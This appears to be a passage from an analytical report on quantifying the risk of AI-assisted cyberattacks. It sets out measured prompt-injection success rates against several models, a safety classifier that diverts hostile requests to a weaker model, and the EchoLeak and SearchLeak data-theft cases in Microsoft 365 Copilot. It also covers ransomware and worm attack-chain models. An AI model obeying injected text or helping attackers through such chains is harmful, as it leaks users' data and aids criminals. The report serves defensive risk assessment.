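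The two coding rows for Opus 5 report tests of the same model on the same 40 scenarios. Between the two tests, Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on a wider variety of attacks, and the attack success rate without safeguards rose from under 3% to over 90%. In FAIR's terms, threat capability increased while the defence stayed the same. A statement such as "The model complies in 5% of cases" is therefore incomplete unless the analyst specifies whose attacks were used. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because Shade trained on the same scenarios it then attacked, and few real attackers can practise on a copy of their target's system.

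The safeguard in the coding rows is a probe that inspects incoming material before the model acts on it, so it corresponds to the example's input filter. It let through about a fifth of the stronger attacker's successes for Opus 5 (18.2 ÷ 90.9), the same as the example's invented 20%, but about four fifths for Sonnet 5. A filter's miss rate evidently depends on the model behind it, so an analyst cannot apply one system's figure to another.

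Anthropic's browser tests added a second layer, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out. With both layers on, none of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Even if those attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.27% at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, 200 attempts a year would produce roughly one success every two years, no better than the invented example. The attacks also came from earlier tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not designed to defeat Fable 5.1.

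Another of Anthropic's results helps show why the unit of analysis should be the system. Fable 5.1 comes with a classifier meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks, and when the classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the earlier coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. Attacks succeeded in 9.8% of those, and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against cyberattacks had sent the hostile text to a model less able to resist it. The comparison is imperfect because the classifier may have diverted the requests with more potent attacks. The diversion made no difference on Gray Swan's broader benchmark.

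Comparisons between companies need similar care. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers beat Opus 5 on that benchmark 0.2% of the time in one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, the test runs included diversion to older models, and the figures for Opus 5 had risen to 0.4% and 4.8%. Gray Swan tested the public versions of OpenAI's and Google's models, which may or may not include extra safeguards. The ranking is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

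OpenAI has published less that an analyst could put into the formula. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the commonly used robustness tests are now too easy for the company's latest models, and that it has trained its own automated attacker to find new weaknesses. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security firm PromptArmor built around long business tasks, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

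These measurements can replace the 5% in the invented example. Gray Swan's benchmark gives 0.1% per attempt for Fable 5.1, which lowers the expected cost to $400 a year if every other value stays the same. The stronger coding attacker gives 18.2% for Opus 5 with the probe on. That figure replaces the example's values for both the filter and the model, and it raises the cost to about $364,000. Neither figure comes from an office assistant reading email, and the company's real attackers are likely to be weaker than Shade. Still, two published results for models of the same generation give costs that differ by a factor of about 900, and most of that difference comes from the choice of attacker.

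### The parts that nobody has measured well

Testers usually pick scenarios in which the harmful act is possible, so their results leave out the permissions factor. A company can estimate that factor by listing what its assistant is allowed to do. The number of attempts is harder to estimate because nobody publishes a count of hostile emails aimed at office assistants.

The security vendor Penligent reports Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of the permission requests from Claude Code, its programming assistant. This shows that users rarely refuse, but it doesn't measure how often they miss attacks, because most of the requests are presumably harmless and should be approved. If user approval did fail 93% of the time, the example's expected cost would rise from $20,000 to $46,500, almost what it would be with no approval step.

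### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and files, shows the whole pathway in a real product. Hostile text from outside the company could make Copilot reveal internal data without any action by the user. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) dates Microsoft's fix to May, and Aim published the details in June under the name EchoLeak.

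In the example, a flaw that needs no click makes the chance that the user fails to stop the act 100%, which alone raises the expected losses from 0.4 to 1.0 a year. EchoLeak is not evidence of how many people would try to exploit it. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. A severity score is not a probability, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstrated weakness with no known loss. The lack of evidence is also less reassuring than usual, since users may be unable to notice an attack of this kind.

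In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says the danger arises when one system can access private data, read text that an attacker can write, and send data out. The office assistant in the example can do all three. Removing any one of these abilities, for instance by giving the part that reads outside mail no access to company files, would bring the permissions factor for this scenario close to zero, as long as the separation holds.

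A year later, researchers disclosed SearchLeak, another way to steal data through the same product. It required the victim to click a link, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft* (2026). The risk therefore depended on user behaviour again, but the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so even a cautious employee had little reason to avoid it and a link filter had little basis for blocking it.

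### The FAIR Institute's advice on generative AI

The FAIR Institute has its own method for risks like these. The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* takes a company through five steps: recognise where it is exposed, write scenarios, quantify them with FAIR, pick out the factors that drive the result, and compare possible responses. It sorts exposure into five kinds:

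- staff using AI tools that the company has not approved ("shadow" AI)
- creating a foundation model of the company's own
- hosting on language models
- using language models that a supplier manages
- active cyberattack

The list is useful mainly as a reminder of where to look for risks. A security team that thinks only of hackers might overlook employees pasting confidential text into a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The Institute's sample result gives a 5% chance of such a leak in the next year, with a loss of $5 million. The expected loss for the year is therefore $250,000, which a manager can compare with the price of a safeguard.

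But the five kinds overlap, because four describe how a company comes to use AI and the fifth describes what an attacker does. An office assistant bought from a supplier belongs under managed models, and once a hostile email arrives, it also belongs under active cyberattack. An analyst who estimates the loss from each kind separately and adds up the results may count the same stolen file twice.

The FAIR Institute suggests that one driver of cyberattack risk is how often employees with access to sensitive data click on phishing emails. That rate would not have helped estimate the risk from EchoLeak, which needed no click. Assessing the assistant requires other measurements, such as how often the model follows hostile text and what its tools then let an attacker do. The Institute's summary of the playbook mentions neither. Its sample result is a single yearly probability that doesn't specify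 the number of attempts, so a reader cannot tell how the risk would change if attempts doubled. *Understanding Generative AI Risk with FAIR* also points to libraries of scenarios and safeguards that the Institute built with Safe Security, whose employee wrote the playbook. These libraries could fill some of the gaps.

In a 2023 talk summarised in the FAIR Institute's *The Good News on AI Risk*, Dropbox analysts Taylor Maze and Tyler Britton advised companies to analyse probable harms, set aside those that are merely possible, and look for data in places such as help-desk tickets and user-testing records. Maze aimed only for "directional accuracy", enough to tell whether a risk is rising or falling and roughly how it compares with others. The company can meet that standard for the office assistant. It can count the hostile emails the filter caught from the filter's log, and estimate how many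 the filter missed by planting harmless test emails and seeing how many get through.

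## Nine models of cyberattacks assisted by AI

The office assistant was the target of an attack, but criminals can also use an AI system as a tool to attack other people. An estimate of that risk has to cover how many criminals there are, how often they try and how well their victims defend themselves. In December 2025 SaferAI, the organisation where Murray and colleagues developed their method, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one, the team estimated the yearly loss in dollars at three levels of AI capability. At the baseline, AI gives attackers no meaningful help. At the second level, every attacker in the scenario uses the best AI of late 2025. At the third, which the team calls saturated, the attackers' AI can solve nearly all the tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks. SaferAI presents the results as illustrations of what such models can show, not as forecasts.

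### The scenarios

Each scenario combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI took the actors from RAND's OC scale, grouped the targets from American and British lists of critical industries, and worked out the attack types with cybersecurity experts. It favoured attacks with a long record and dropped near-duplicates, unrealistic combinations such as hobbyists sabotaging a power grid, and attacks where it expected AI to make little difference.

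| | Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the payment details on a real invoice |
| 2 | OC2 | Clinics, law firms and others with sensitive data | Entry with bought passwords, data theft, extortion |
| 3 | OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing that installs password-stealing software, then selling the access |
| 4 | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
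| 5 | OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware, entering through flawed web software |
| 6 | OC3 | Large companies | The same |
| 7 | OC4 | Regional electricity distributor | Sabotage that starts in the office network and reaches the control systems |
| 8 | OC4 | Electricity company serving several US states | The same |
| 9 | OC5 | Large defence contractor | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

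Scenarios 5 and 6 differ mainly in the size of the victim, as do 7 and 8. SaferAI paired them to see whether AI lets attackers move up to larger and better-defended targets.

### The formula and the attack steps

In every scenario,

yearly loss = actors × attempts per actor × P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × … × damage per success

where P(step 2 | step 1) is the probability that the second step succeeds once the first has.

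The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK has 14 tactics, which are an attacker's goals, such as getting into a network (initial access) or spreading from one machine to others (lateral movement). Under each tactic, it lists techniques, which are ways to achieve that goal. Techniques for initial access include phishing and exploiting a flaw in a public website.

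SaferAI includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack and no other factor already covers it. For example, ransomware gangs try to hide from security software at almost every stage, so a separate factor for hiding would count the same difficulty twice. When several techniques could achieve a tactic, the formula depends on whether the attacker needs all of them, can try each in turn, or has time for only one.

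Multiplying the probabilities of each step given the previous one gives the right result if attackers must pass every earlier step to reach the next, but real attackers repeat and reorder ATT&CK's tactics. A gang may need to spread across a network five times in one attack, and the expert has to combine all five into a single probability. The models also treat each step as either a success or a failure. In scenario 5, a gang that steals a company's files but fails to encrypt its computers counts as having failed, even though many gangs now extort money with stolen files alone.

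### Ransomware at a small company, without AI

SaferAI worked through scenario 5 in the most detail. In this scenario, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a known software flaw that the company has not fixed. The gang copies confidential files, encrypts the originals, and demands payment both for unlocking them and for not publishing the copies, which is called double extortion. The gang is an affiliate, meaning it rents its ransomware from a larger criminal group for about a fifth of each ransom.

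Nobody has a census of such gangs, so SaferAI estimated their number by starting from a larger group. It assumed that there are 700 affiliates worldwide and that about 200 of them are OC3 groups. It then assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those use double extortion, and that 29% of those enter through software flaws. That leaves about nine, which SaferAI rounded to ten, with a 90% range from one to 40.

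The team had three rough estimates of the number of attempts a year. A ten-person gang's working hours allow about 150. Dividing recorded successes by an assumed success rate of 10% gives 350. A gang that wants one paid ransom a month would need 400. SaferAI settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

The next table gives its success probabilities for the technical steps. It set two preparatory tactics, scanning for victims and gathering tools, at 100% because an attack cannot begin without them.

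| Step | What the gang must do | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get in through the flawed software | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | Run its own code on the company's machines | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | Find the valuable files and the backups | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
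| Collection | Gather files worth stealing | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with its malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | Send the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | Encrypt data and disable backups | 80% | 60–90% |

The best guesses multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the company about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000 per attack on average. The baseline is therefore

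10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

SaferAI rounds the damage to $0.8 million and reports $102 million.

As a check, the team scaled up the ransoms in its model to the whole population of affiliates and got about $600 million a year, not far from one published estimate of $813 million for all ransoms paid in 2024. This gives some support to the ransom figures, but the check leaves out recovery costs, which make up four fifths of the damage. The recovery figure may be too high because it comes from a survey that asked companies about their most significant attack.

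The estimate of the number of attempts looks weakest. Two of the three figures behind it assume a 10% success rate, but SaferAI's own steps give 6.4%, which would raise those figures from 350 and 400 to about 550 and 625. The unit is also a problem. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. SaferAI treats figures like this as successes per person and multiplies by ten for a gang, but elsewhere it defines an affiliate as the whole gang. Two convicted LockBit members each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years, which supports counting by person. But if each affiliate in the LockBit records is a gang, the model's 13 successes per gang per year is about four times too high.

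This kind of error distorts the dollar estimates more than the uplift. Uplift is the assisted loss divided by the baseline loss, so an error that makes both four times too high cancels out. However, some of SaferAI's ransomware statistics come from 2024 and 2025, when criminals already had chatbots, while its baseline is defined as a world in which attackers' AI cannot solve even the easiest of the benchmark tasks SaferAI uses. If AI had already raised those figures, the estimated uplift is too small.

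### Two benchmarks as risk indicators

SaferAI reviewed more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks as possible risk indicators, rejected most of them as unrealistic or unreliably scored, and kept Cybench and BountyBench.

Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver breaks into a system or a cipher to find a hidden piece of text. Its difficulty measure is the time the fastest human team needed. *BountyBench* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and UC Berkeley, uses real flaws in 25 systems from open-source projects that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Its tasks are to detect a new flaw, exploit a given one, or patch it. SaferAI used the detection tasks, which are the hardest. Since BountyBench has no reliable difficulty order, SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four different ways, combined the four lists, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check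 part of the result.

SaferAI then pairs each factor with one of the two benchmarks, such as BountyBench for gaining an administrator's rights. Some pairings are weak. SaferAI pairs ransom negotiation with Cybench, reasoning that the benchmark's cryptography puzzles give some indication of the quality of a gang's encryption, but it concedes that neither benchmark suits the purpose.

Turning a real model's score into a difficulty level takes another approximation. The best agent on BountyBench at the time, OpenAI's Codex, had detected five flaws, or 12.5%, with up to three tries at each. In SaferAI's order from 1 (easiest) to 47, these were tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and their ranks add up to 113. The team then added the ranks from 1 upward and stopped before the total exceeded 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so the model treats the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. This credits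 Codex with twelve easier tasks it had not solved and ignores three harder ones that it had. Any single "hardest task solved" hides the fact that real systems do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty.

Both scores are now old. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task in a 35-task subset of Cybench at the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026). It thus reached the Cybench level that SaferAI had treated as hypothetical about four months earlier, in December 2025. BountyBench seems to have no comparable recent score. The results page of Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* covers ten agents and has only 28% of its grid filled in, so the 12.5% from 2025 gives little idea of what current models can do.

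The missing BountyBench score matters more than the Cybench score, because the human experts' estimates of risk rose much more steeply with BountyBench. Developers have meanwhile moved to other tests. Anthropic, for example, started with Cybench in February 2025 and later added harder benchmarks such as CyberGym and ExploitBench. Once models reach the maximum score on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing working attacks. SaferAI's saturated level is therefore best read as a minimum for today's strongest models on Cybench.

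### Asking experts, and asking a language model to act as experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They assessed only scenario 5. Each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates, covering ten uncertain factors with five benchmark tasks for each. The experts followed the elicitation procedure described earlier, with two private rounds separated by an online workshop led by experienced forecasters. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

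At the workshop, some experts expected AI to bring new gangs into the business. Others replied that the main barriers have always been money and reputation rather than technical skill, since LockBit asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin and victims are more likely to pay a gang with a known name. On the number of attempts, some experts pointed out that finding flaws and writing attack code take up most of a gang's time, and that AI can shorten both. Others doubted that gangs would want to make many more attacks, because these attract the police. Some of the widest disagreement was about ransom payment, because the experts could not agree on whether an AI that is good at code would also be good at negotiation.

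The experts seemed to find the task hard. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine, although experts who disagree with the group might be expected to give wider ranges.

The exercise took too many resources for SaferAI to repeat it for the other eight scenarios. Instead, SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. The table shows the simulated experts' most likely values for scenario 5 next to the baseline.

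| Factor | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
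| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

SaferAI asked for no new estimates of the other four steps because each already succeeds at least 85% of the time, which leaves AI little to improve. With those four at their baseline values, the chance of a successful attack rises from 6.4% to about 10% with late-2025 AI and 13% at the saturated level. When all the factors are multiplied, ten modest changes raise yearly losses from $104 million at the baseline to about $245 million with late-2025 AI and $560 million at the saturated level.

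SaferAI's simulation gives different totals, with a most likely value of $103 million for late-2025 AI (90% range $9 million to $1.7 billion) and $196 million at the saturated level. The baseline of $102 million was calculated differently, so its closeness to $103 million does not show that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of best guesses, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution with a long upper tail. In such a distribution the peak lies well below the average, and the most likely value of a product is not the product of the most likely values. SaferAI therefore measures uplift by dividing the average loss with AI by the average loss without it.

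### How far the simulated experts can stand in for human ones

The simulated experts' estimates of the step probabilities in scenario 5 were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%.

The second gap changes the total far more. Lowering five step probabilities by 6% each cuts the chance of success by 27%, while lowering the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage by 70% each cuts the loss by 97%. The human experts' increase in total risk was larger, in places by more than a factor of ten, even though SaferAI matched late-2025 AI to an easier Cybench task for them than for the simulated experts. The fastest human team took 11 minutes on the easier task, compared with 43 minutes on the one used for the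 simulated experts. SaferAI used the easier task because the human experts had assessed fewer tasks.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this may only be because one model played all five roles, so their estimates were not independent. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, although the instructions said that the AI could solve all the easier ones too. In the table, the estimates for execution and ransom payment both drop slightly at the saturated level. SaferAI suggests that the model may have responded to how relevant each task was, or may have judged difficulty more accurately than SaferAI's ranking did.

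The comparison tests only one scenario, which is a small test, and it can't show whether the simulated experts are accurate, only how close they are to nine human experts, because nobody knows the true values. It gives more support for using the simulated experts to estimate step probabilities than to estimate quantities. The results for the other eight scenarios depend on both kinds of estimate.

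### What changed across the nine scenarios

With late-2025 AI, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top-tier states. The expected loss from phishing by hobbyists rose most, because the simulated experts thought that AI already helped to write personal emails and collect information about their recipients. SaferAI had picked scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so the rate of seven out of nine does not apply to cyberattacks in general.

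Among attackers other than hobbyists, gains from AI did not consistently rise or fall with skill. The source of the increase also varied by scenario. In the data-theft scenario, for example, late-2025 AI did not raise the chance that an attack succeeds, but the number of attacks grew more than in most other scenarios.

The paired scenarios gave no clear sign that AI leads attackers to choose larger victims. More gangs attacked small companies with ransomware, while the number attacking large companies barely changed. For power utilities, the number of attackers targeting large ones grew relative to the number targeting small ones, mainly between late-2025 and saturated AI, but successful attacks increased less against large utilities than against small ones.

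The steps where attacks tend to fail also shifted. SaferAI measures how much of a bottleneck a step is by taking the negative logarithm of its success probability as a share of the total for all steps, so a step that always succeeds scores zero. In the baseline best guesses for scenario 5, execution accounts for 25% of the total and initial access for 19%. Using the human experts' estimates, SaferAI found that privilege escalation was a bigger bottleneck than lateral movement without AI, but a smaller one with late-2025 AI. At the saturated level, initial access became a smaller bottleneck than either of them.

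A defender could use this reversal to decide what to strengthen first, but it is fragile. In the baseline best guesses, lateral movement is already the harder step, at 65% against 70% for privilege escalation. Privilege escalation comes out harder without AI, probably because its range reaches down to 25%, which lowers its average.

A step can also be a bottleneck because it takes a lot of resources, even if it usually succeeds. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues that counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least a tenth of an attack's resources, and then measures how much AI reduces the resources needed. SaferAI's formula could represent such a saving only as more attempts or more gangs, the factors its experts found hardest to estimate.

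### Dividing the increase among the factors

When several factors rise together, the share of the increase attributed to each depends on the order in which they are changed. In the invented fraud example at the start, AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate by half, which raised the yearly loss from $4.8 million to $14.4 million. If the attempts change first, they add $4.8 million and the success rate adds another $4.8 million. If the success rate changes first, it adds $2.4 million and the attempts add $7.2 million.

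Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, averages over all possible orders. Here it gives $6 million to the attempts and $3.6 million to the success rate. SaferAI applies it to the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each factor adds the same amount in every order and there is nothing left to average:

contribution of a factor = log(value with AI ÷ baseline value)

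Doubling the attempts contributes log 2, or 63% of the total, and the higher success rate contributes log 1.5, or 37%. SaferAI divides each contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all contributions, so a factor that falls gets a negative share.

This formula attributes 57% of the increase in scenario 5 to the chance of success, 21% to the number of gangs, 13% to damage and 8% to attempts per gang, using the most likely values for late-2025 AI. SaferAI uses averages instead, which can give different shares. No factor dominated across its nine scenarios, and the most important factor in one scenario could be negligible or negative in another. Attempts per actor was never the most important factor. The simulated experts' stated reasons were that more attacks increase exposure to the police and need more infrastructure. But the simulated experts gave lower values than humans did for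 quantities, including attempts, so a human panel might rank this factor higher.

SaferAI also divided the change in the chance of success among ATT&CK's tactics. Execution, impact, initial access, lateral movement and privilege escalation had the most influence. In scenario 5 these are the only five technical steps for which anyone gave a new estimate, so the list partly reflects which questions SaferAI asked. The shares also don't show how large the total change is, because their absolute values add up to 100% whether the loss has risen by 5% or by a factor of five.

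### Why the expected loss fell in two scenarios

The simulated experts explained the two falls by predicting that late-2025 AI would slow down or mislead highly skilled attackers, though they thought a top-tier state could largely avoid the problem. That is possible, but a lasting fall would be odd, because attackers can stop using a tool that they find gets in the way.

SaferAI points to a second cause in its own procedure. Many baseline ranges are lopsided, with a long tail of high values that pulls up the average. The simulated experts saw these ranges but often answered with narrower and more symmetrical ones. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is

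(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

For example, a baseline with a best guess of 10 gangs and limits of 1 and 40, treated for simplicity as hard limits, has an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI helps a little and answers 11, with limits of 6 and 18, the best guess rises by 10% but the average falls to 11.3. In the espionage scenario all four main factors fell, and small falls in several factors multiply into a large one. The same effect probably hides some of the increase in other scenarios, since SaferAI found individual factors falling there as well. One fix would be to ask directly for the change from the baseline, so that the uncertainty about the baseline appears on both sides of the comparison.

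### What the models hold fixed

Defences stay the same in all nine scenarios while the attackers' AI improves. SaferAI justifies this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and small companies may well be slow to adopt it. But scenario 5 depends on companies leaving known flaws unpatched, and AI that finds and patches flaws would leave fewer companies vulnerable before any gang attacked. SaferAI also treats the factors as independent, so the models cannot represent attackers responding to profit or companies spending more on security after heavy losses. Some critics would rather ask experts to estimate the total damage directly.

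The attackers also have unrestricted access to the model, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have modified a model whose weights anyone can download. SaferAI left safeguards out because determined users could still bypass them in 2025, and it suggests adding the probability that an attacker obtains access. That probability should multiply only the uplift, not the whole loss, because gangs without AI would attack as before. If a quarter of the gangs in scenario 5 had access, the yearly loss would be about $139 million instead of $245 million.

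Finally, the method needs an existing attack to start from. If hobbyists never attack uranium plants today, the baseline has zero actors and zero attempts, and multiplying these by any factor still gives zero, even if AI makes such an attack possible. Someone would have to estimate the new number of attackers from scratch, including how many of the people newly able to attack would want to.

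## Computer worms and the difference between ability and willingness

SaferAI's nine models start from attacks that already happen. In a report for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, Halstead and Righetti estimate the risk from computer worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on large numbers of machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, so its makers do not have to break into each one separately. Many hackers would launch such a worm if they could, but only a few states can today. The report splits the risk into capability (could a class of attackers launch such a worm?), willingness (would anyone in that class do it?) and economic damage.

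### One scarce skill

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for one that infects a machine without its user doing anything, lets the attacker run any program there, gives the attacker at least administrator rights, and works on more than ten million machines. They argue that developing one is harder than all the other work on a worm combined.

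Halstead and Righetti's main evidence is the leak of EternalBlue, an exploit of this kind that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had by 2012. NSA analysts had reportedly spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the code. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit and published it in April 2017. North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry four weeks later, and Russian hackers used it in NotPetya that June. These are the only major worm attacks since 2009 in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use.

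Prices also suggest that the skill is scarce. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit, while the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000. If lone hackers could develop elite exploits, there would be many more for sale and the price would fall sharply.

However, the leak shows that getting the exploit is not the only obstacle. Anyone could download EternalBlue, yet no hobbyist or lone professional is known to have launched a comparable attack before most computers had the fix. Within about a month, someone built a worm, EternalRocks, from seven of the leaked tools, but it carried nothing destructive. Even the North Korean team behind WannaCry made many errors in its code.

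It is also unclear whether the leak made North Korea and Russia more able to attack or more willing. They may have been unable to develop such an exploit themselves, or they may have had their own and preferred to save them for spying, since an exploit loses most of its value once a worm has revealed it. Halstead and Righetti think Russia probably had the ability and North Korea probably did not, but they do not settle the question.

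A worm might also spread without an elite exploit. The model leaves out worms that change their own code after release, but *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes an AI-driven worm that adapts as it spreads. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* reports that the prototype ran only in an isolated virtual environment and that such worms do not depend on a single weakness. If the approach works on real networks, attackers could avoid the bottleneck, and the GovAI estimate would cover only part of the risk from worms.

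### The most willing attackers are the least able

Between 1998 and 2005, individuals with modest skills launched many worms, some apparently just to show what they could do. One, ILOVEYOU, infected about 50 million machines in 2000. Email filters and automatic updates later put such attacks beyond most individuals. Halstead and Righetti infer that some people still want to launch worms but no longer can, and that among roughly a million hobbyists, at least one would almost certainly release a destructive worm if it were possible.

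Organised groups have more to lose. The criminals behind the Conficker worm infected about ten million machines in 2008 but never used them for a major attack because the worm had attracted so much attention. The payment addresses linked to WannaCry received only about $250,000, whereas North Korea stole $81 million in a single targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but also hit Russian companies.

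Ability rises with an attacker's resources, while willingness mostly falls. Each class of attacker is assessed separately because an average over all attackers would combine hobbyists' willingness with states' skill.

There is little evidence about willingness for the stronger classes. The estimate for the most capable states starts from one destructive worm in 26 years, or about 4% a year, and is lowered to 3% because such states would rarely gain from another.

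### Working through the baseline

The model sorts attackers by the highest level they can reach on the OC scale. The table gives the authors' median estimates for one year without further progress in AI. The last column is the product of the three percentages before it.

| Class | Number of actors | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work | At least one would attack if able | Chance of an attack |
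|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: hobbyists | About 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| OC2: lone professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| OC3: teams of ten | 100–1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| OC4: capable states | 10–50 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| OC5: top states | About 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Adding the last column would count years with two attacks twice, so the model multiplies the chances that each class does *not* attack:

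chance of at least one attack = 1 − (0.99993 × 0.9992 × 0.9868 × 0.9715) ≈ 4.2%

The remaining factor is damage. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of WannaCry at $1 billion to $4 billion and that of NotPetya at about $10 billion. Both could have been much worse, but a researcher found an off switch in WannaCry within seven hours, and NotPetya spread only inside the networks it had already entered. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion in 2017, and they use a range of $1 billion to $150 billion in their estimates. With a 4.2% chance of an attack, the expected damage is $420 million a year if an attack costs $10 billion, and $6.3 billion if it costs $150 billion. These figures only approximate their published results, which come from a Monte Carlo simulation over the full ranges.

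The number of actors in a class affects the result only through willingness, because a larger class is more likely to include someone who would attack. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate factor for the number of actors might have been better. Capability is also all-or-nothing within a class, so the 33% for capable states is the chance that all of them can develop an elite exploit, not the share of them that can.

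The calculation also has no factor for attackers stealing an exploit or finding one online, as those behind both 2017 worms did. This omission may help explain why 4.2% is only about a third of the historical rate of roughly 13% a year, which is based on two attacks since 2009.

### When lone hackers gain the skill

To estimate uplift, Halstead and Righetti imagine a study showing that AI enables a quarter of OC2 hackers to find flaws and write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. They assume that anyone can download the model, which has no safeguards. They estimate that the expected damage from the first major attack would then rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide uncertainty. They count only the first attack because that attack could either prompt better security or inspire copycats.

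The paper does not tabulate each class's capability under uplift, but its baseline table shows how much the risk depends on the work besides developing an exploit. Suppose AI raises lone professionals' chance of being able to develop an exploit from 0.1% to 25% and changes nothing else. Their chance of an attack becomes 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7%, and the total for all classes rises only from 4.2% to 5.8%. If AI also makes the rest of the work easy, raising the 8% to 100%, the lone professionals' chance rises to 21% and the total to about 25%. At $10 billion per attack, the added damage is about $160 million a year in the first case and $2 billion in the second.

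Halstead and Righetti think that an AI able to write elite exploits would probably help with the rest of a worm too, because both depend on general coding ability. That is plausible, but a test of exploit-writing alone would not show it. A developer using this model would need to test both exploit-writing and the ability to help with the rest of a worm.

Treating capability as all-or-nothing probably understates the uplift. If a quarter of lone professionals become able, thousands of people gain the skill, which is different from a one-in-four chance that the whole class gains it. Suppose each member of the class is equally likely to be willing, independently of the others, and the rest of the work is easy. If there is an 85% chance that at least one person in the full class is willing, there is a 38% chance that at least one person in the able quarter is. Multiplying 85% by one quarter gives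 only 21%.

### Similar totals from different attackers

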